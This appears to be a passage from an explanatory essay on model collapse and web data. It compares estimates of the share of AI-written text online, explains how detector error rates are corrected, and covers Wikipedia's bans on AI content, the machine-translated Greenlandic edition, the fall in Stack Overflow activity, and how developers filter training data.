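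The theory for bell curves may soon be complete. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), which is about forecasting the loss of rare kinds of data after a single generation, cites a new paper whose title describes collapse as avoidable "even as real data vanishes". The cited paper derives a sharp criterion for when repeated fitting stays stable. This agrees with the finding of Kazdan and colleagues that accumulated data keep a bell curve stable even as the share of real data goes to zero.

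The classic experiments also follow a single line of models, each trained on the output of the one before. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines the situation on the web, where many companies' models train on one another's text. If the bell-curve loop is run a hundred times independently, it produces narrow curves in a hundred different places, and pooling their output would restore most of the original spread. But real developers start from overlapping archives and sometimes train on their competitors' output, so their models are likely to drift partly in the same direction, and pooling would restore less.

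Some developers now use synthetic data on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data. Such a recipe does not contradict the mathematics of collapse, which describes models that take in earlier output unselectively, whereas developers who commission data can choose the topics, the generating model and the checks.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that, across this research, stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers retain and the growth of the training set. Developers largely control the quality of the first model and the growth of the training set, but the share of real data also depends on whether people keep publishing their own work and whether software can recognise it.

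## Wikipedia and the open web as sources of training data

Developers who train language models on web text can still use old pages, so their situation is closer to the model-collapse experiments that kept earlier data than to those that discarded it. Their main source, Common Crawl, has saved snapshots of the web since 2008, and billions of its pages date from before ChatGPT. But each new snapshot contains more machine-written text than the last, and published estimates of the share range from 10% to 90%.

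### Measuring the share

The most thorough estimate of AI text on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, kept only those with at least 500 characters of main text, and ran AI-text detectors on them. In August 2026, about 24% of the pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

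These figures are corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The main detector, an open version of Pangram, caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English texts in tests and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. If it flags 270 of 1,000 English pages, and x of the 1,000 really contain AI text, then 0.725x + 0.045(1,000 − x) = 270, so x is about 331. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with a second detector for pages with English text and separate error rates for different kinds of site. They assumed that every flag on a page from before 2022 was a mistake, and tested this by running 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged two.

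Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), used the same archive and the same open detector a month earlier and found signs of AI in only 10% of 10,000 English pages. Much of the gap comes from the choice of pages. Visokay's minimum length excludes about 42% of the pages in the archive. If the excluded pages contain no AI text, 32.8% of the rest is about 19% of the total, and a detector that misses 27.5% of AI text would find about 14%. Bestvater and colleagues also gave the detector all the text on each page, which usually includes menus and notices, and set their own threshold for flagging a page.

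Old pages lower both figures. In Pew Research Center's July sample, 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. According to Pew, only 10 to 15% of pages have such a date, and they may not be typical. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports about 35%, for English-language sites newly saved by the Internet Archive in mid-2025. The match is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure covers pages published over more than three and a half years, while the paper's covers new sites from a year before Pew's sample.

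*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only dated English articles and listicles, the kinds of page that companies publish to attract search traffic. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each with error rates below 2% in the firm's tests, and found that about half of the new articles were mainly AI text. But it tested the detectors on unedited AI articles, so the error rates may be higher for drafts that a person has revised.

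Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, published a rival estimate. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reported that the company's own detector found some AI text on 74.2% of 900,000 new English pages.

| Study | Pages | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All ages and languages, August 2026 | Any AI-written or AI-edited text, corrected for errors | 24% |
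| Bestvater and colleagues | English, all ages, July 2026 | Detector score above a threshold | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | Detector score above a threshold | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph written by or with AI | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI text | 50% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |

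### "Contains AI text" and "written by AI"

Ahrefs classed only 2.5% of the pages it studied as "pure AI", and AI text made up more than 70% of the page on at most 18% of them. The headline figure therefore consists mostly of pages that the detector classed as a mix of human and AI writing.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles no longer have a purely human or purely machine author, but a detector can also report a mixture where there is none. If a program checks a page in 20 passages and wrongly flags 2% of human passages, about a third of wholly human pages (1 − 0.98^20) will appear to contain some AI text. Ahrefs classed 71.7% of its pages as mixed but gives no error rates, so nobody can correct for false flags. In Graphite's sample, Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles and GPTZero called 6.4% mixed. The samples differ,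 but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

Ahrefs also tested one page from each site, which gives a hairdresser's website the same weight as a national newspaper's. Small sites contain more AI text, so this raises the average.

The 90% figure predates all these measurements. Its usual source is Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes. According to Harrison, in *Experts*, the report says that unnamed experts thought as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". The forecast covered all kinds of media, including material that people had only altered with AI.

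*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that machine translation makes up a large part of all online text in smaller languages. Another popular claim, that AI produced 57% of the web, misreads this paper. The 57% is the share of sentences that existed in three or more languages, out of a collection of sentences that had a translation elsewhere on the web. Most web text was not in that collection.

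### Where the new text appears

AI text is more common on less prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Harvard and the Internet Archive, contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest groups accounted for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. About 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites contained AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. A developer who favours well-connected sites therefore gets much less machine text than one who samples at random.

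The studies disagree about the trend. Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Over roughly the same period, Visokay's estimate of the AI-written share of all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year previously. If half of new pages were AI text and nothing else changed, the share of all pages should grow more slowly as it approached half. The faster growth may come from owners rewriting old pages with AI, or from AI spreading in product descriptions and other pages that Graphite left out. Neither study tests these explanations.

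Machine text is not necessarily worse than human text. Dolezal and colleagues had fact-checkers examine claims from each monthly sample and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false claims, though with only 33 months of data they could have missed a modest effect. They also found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, by their measure. This matters for training because experiments on model collapse suggest that variety declines before average quality does.

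### How English Wikipedia tightened its rules

Wikipedia influences language models far more than its size would suggest. OpenAI gave it 3% of the training mix for GPT-3 in 2020, about five times its share of the collected text, because its articles are dense with facts and volunteers correct them, though correction takes time, as peer review does.

The best-known estimate of AI text in new Wikipedia articles dates from 2024. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff calibrated their detectors to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles were usually lower quality and often promoted their subject. The English figure is far below the share of AI text on new websites, perhaps because Wikipedia's volunteers delete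 a lot of bad material and its readers can see who changed what.

In August 2025 English Wikipedia began allowing suspected machine-written articles to be deleted without the usual week or so of discussion. The rule covers articles with plain signs that nobody checked the text, such as a chatbot's remark to its user or references to works that don't exist. arXiv relies on much the same evidence for its one-year ban. A later Wikipedia guideline banned generating new articles from scratch with AI but did not address AI text in existing ones.

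On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Information Age gives the vote as 40 to 2. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that complaints about AI text had been overwhelming the editors. According to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, they may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other languages' Wikipedias into English.

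Wikipedia's rule against AI-generated text is hard to enforce. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the rule's warning that some people naturally write like a language model, and that style alone does not justify a penalty. Editors have to check whether the text follows from its sources, as they would for a human contributor. Repeated misuse can lead to a suspension or a permanent ban, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that it is unclear how Wikipedia will identify AI-generated text. The main benefit may be that editors can now remove bad AI text without arguing over every sentence. The German edition has gone further with a comprehensive ban, which almost two thirds of voters supported, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

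### The Greenlandic edition

These rules rely on enough people being able to read the articles. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, and in two decades only one or two of them contributed to its Wikipedia, according to the statement reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. People who did not speak the language filled the site with machine translations, at first from experimental Greenlandic programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes how Kenneth Wehr tried to rescue the edition and found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. In 2025 the committee of volunteers that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed to close it, stating that the machine text was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

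Other small editions have similar problems. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, and estimated that over two thirds of the longer pages contained uncorrected machine translation. The volunteers' figures are impressions, not counts, but even 20% would be a serious problem.

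The harm is much greater in these languages because Wikipedia can supply a much larger share of the text a model learns from. Suppose a model learns English from ten trillion words, of which five billion come from Wikipedia. If 5% of the Wikipedia text were bad, it would make up 0.0025% of the model's English. Now suppose that a small language has two million words online, half of them in its Wikipedia, and that half of the Wikipedia text is bad. A quarter of the model's text in that language would then be bad. Translation programs also tend to repeat their mistakes, so the model may see a wrong word ending more often than the right one.

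The errors can then feed back into the translation models. A company trains a translator partly on Wikipedia, an enthusiast uses the translator to write more articles, and the company trains the next version on those. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, expects that Wikipedia "will be reflected in the AI models for these languages". This loop is closer to the laboratory experiments than anything in English, because there is little other text in these languages to dilute the errors. Nobody has yet measured how much worse it has made a particular model.

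Closing a Wikipedia edition stops new damage, but older copies remain in archives such as Common Crawl. A date cut-off does little to exclude the machine translations, which began before ChatGPT. Visokay's open detector also performed poorly, identifying only 36.3% of the AI text in a non-English test. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages on which the team could not test it. The 17% figure for non-English pages may therefore leave out a lot of poor translation.

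### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Chatbots can also reduce the supply of new human writing. Programmers have asked and answered questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008, and their posts have been valuable training data. The number of questions was already declining before ChatGPT's release, so a fall afterwards does not prove that ChatGPT caused it.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT should have affected less: its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The team treats this as a minimum, since some people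 on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. Experienced members cut back about as much as others, and readers rated the remaining posts much as before, so chatbots were not only answering beginners' repetitive questions.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline, but newer users accounted for most of it in their data. They found no similar decline in Reddit's programming groups, and suggest that social ties kept people there. The disagreement about who left matters because a site that loses beginners may have fewer experts later, while one that loses experts gets worse answers immediately. Both studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release.

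When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on a public site, only the programmer and the company that runs the chatbot have the conversation, and the company may be able to train on it. A public answer helps everyone who later searches for the problem, including other companies that train models. The shift to chatbots is a form of enclosure, even if each programmer gets a better answer sooner.

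### What developers do with the text

Developers discard most of the data they collect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta models trained on text up to the end of 2023, when only around 5% of web pages contained AI text, judging by Visokay's trend. An earlier cut-off would have excluded nearly all AI text, but the models would have known nothing about recent events.

The Llama team also removed duplicates, including nearly identical pages and lines that recurred too often. This is effective against copied advertisements and website menus, but does little against text from a language model, which can describe the same product in many ways.

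Quality classifiers, programs that score each page, do more of the filtering. Meta trained one to recognise the kind of text that Wikipedia cites. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a Llama model rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. They kept about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Such a classifier scores pages on quality, not origin, so it would accept a clear AI-written explanation of photosynthesis. It may also reject useful pages that are badly written or about an unusual subject, as a filter based on a model's own confidence can.

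Developers could filter with a detector instead. With the error rates above, the open detector would reduce the AI share of English-only pages from about 33% to about 12%, while discarding 4.5% of the human pages. For pages without English, it would reduce the share only from 17% to about 12%, even if it never flagged a human page. It wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, so filtering with it would discard more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages.

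Better detectors exist. Pangram's commercial version made almost no errors on medium and long passages in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago study. But Pangram charges by the word, so Visokay's team used it only for checks. At the speed the team recorded, one copy of the open detector would need about 20 months to process the roughly 1.6 billion usable pages in a typical snapshot.

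Some companies pay for text. In 2024 Google signed an agreement with Reddit, and OpenAI signed one with Stack Overflow. Such contracts give developers recent material from sites with human moderators, though the moderators still have to keep out machine-generated text.

Developers also train on machine text deliberately. According to Microsoft's 2024 technical report on its phi-4 model, synthetic data made up most of the training material. Developers can run generated code against tests and compare mathematical answers with known solutions, then train only on what passes. Dolezal and colleagues expect web contamination to have little effect on the later stages of training, because most of the data used there is newly made or comes from practice environments. Models are exposed mainly in the first stage, when they train on web text.

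### Whether released models show collapse

Language models have improved greatly while the web has filled with their output. In 2022 the best public chatbot often failed at multi-step arithmetic, and by 2026 a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on distances between points. If contamination caused the rapid breakdown seen in the replacement experiments, it would be visible by now.

Slower damage would be harder to detect. Developers have increased computing power, improved their filters and added practice on tasks with checkable answers, and any of these could hide a loss from worse web text. A fair test would train two models that differ only in whether their web text includes machine-written pages. For a leading model, training the second would cost about as much as training the first. Companies also choose which models to release, so the public may never see a model whose training went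 badly.

The usual tests also measure little of what is most at risk under the theory. They concentrate on mathematics, programming and widely known facts, mostly in English. A model could forget a village's history or a rare grammatical form without scoring lower. Researchers would have to ask successive models the same obscure questions to detect such losses, and the results would be hard to interpret because newer models are also trained on more old text and can search the web.

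Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022 are free, so outside researchers with enough computing power can use them to train a model in English. They lack recent text of known origin, which large companies can buy or collect from their own users. Speakers of Greenlandic have a harder problem, because even the older web text in their language contains machine translation, and few people read the language well enough to filter it out.
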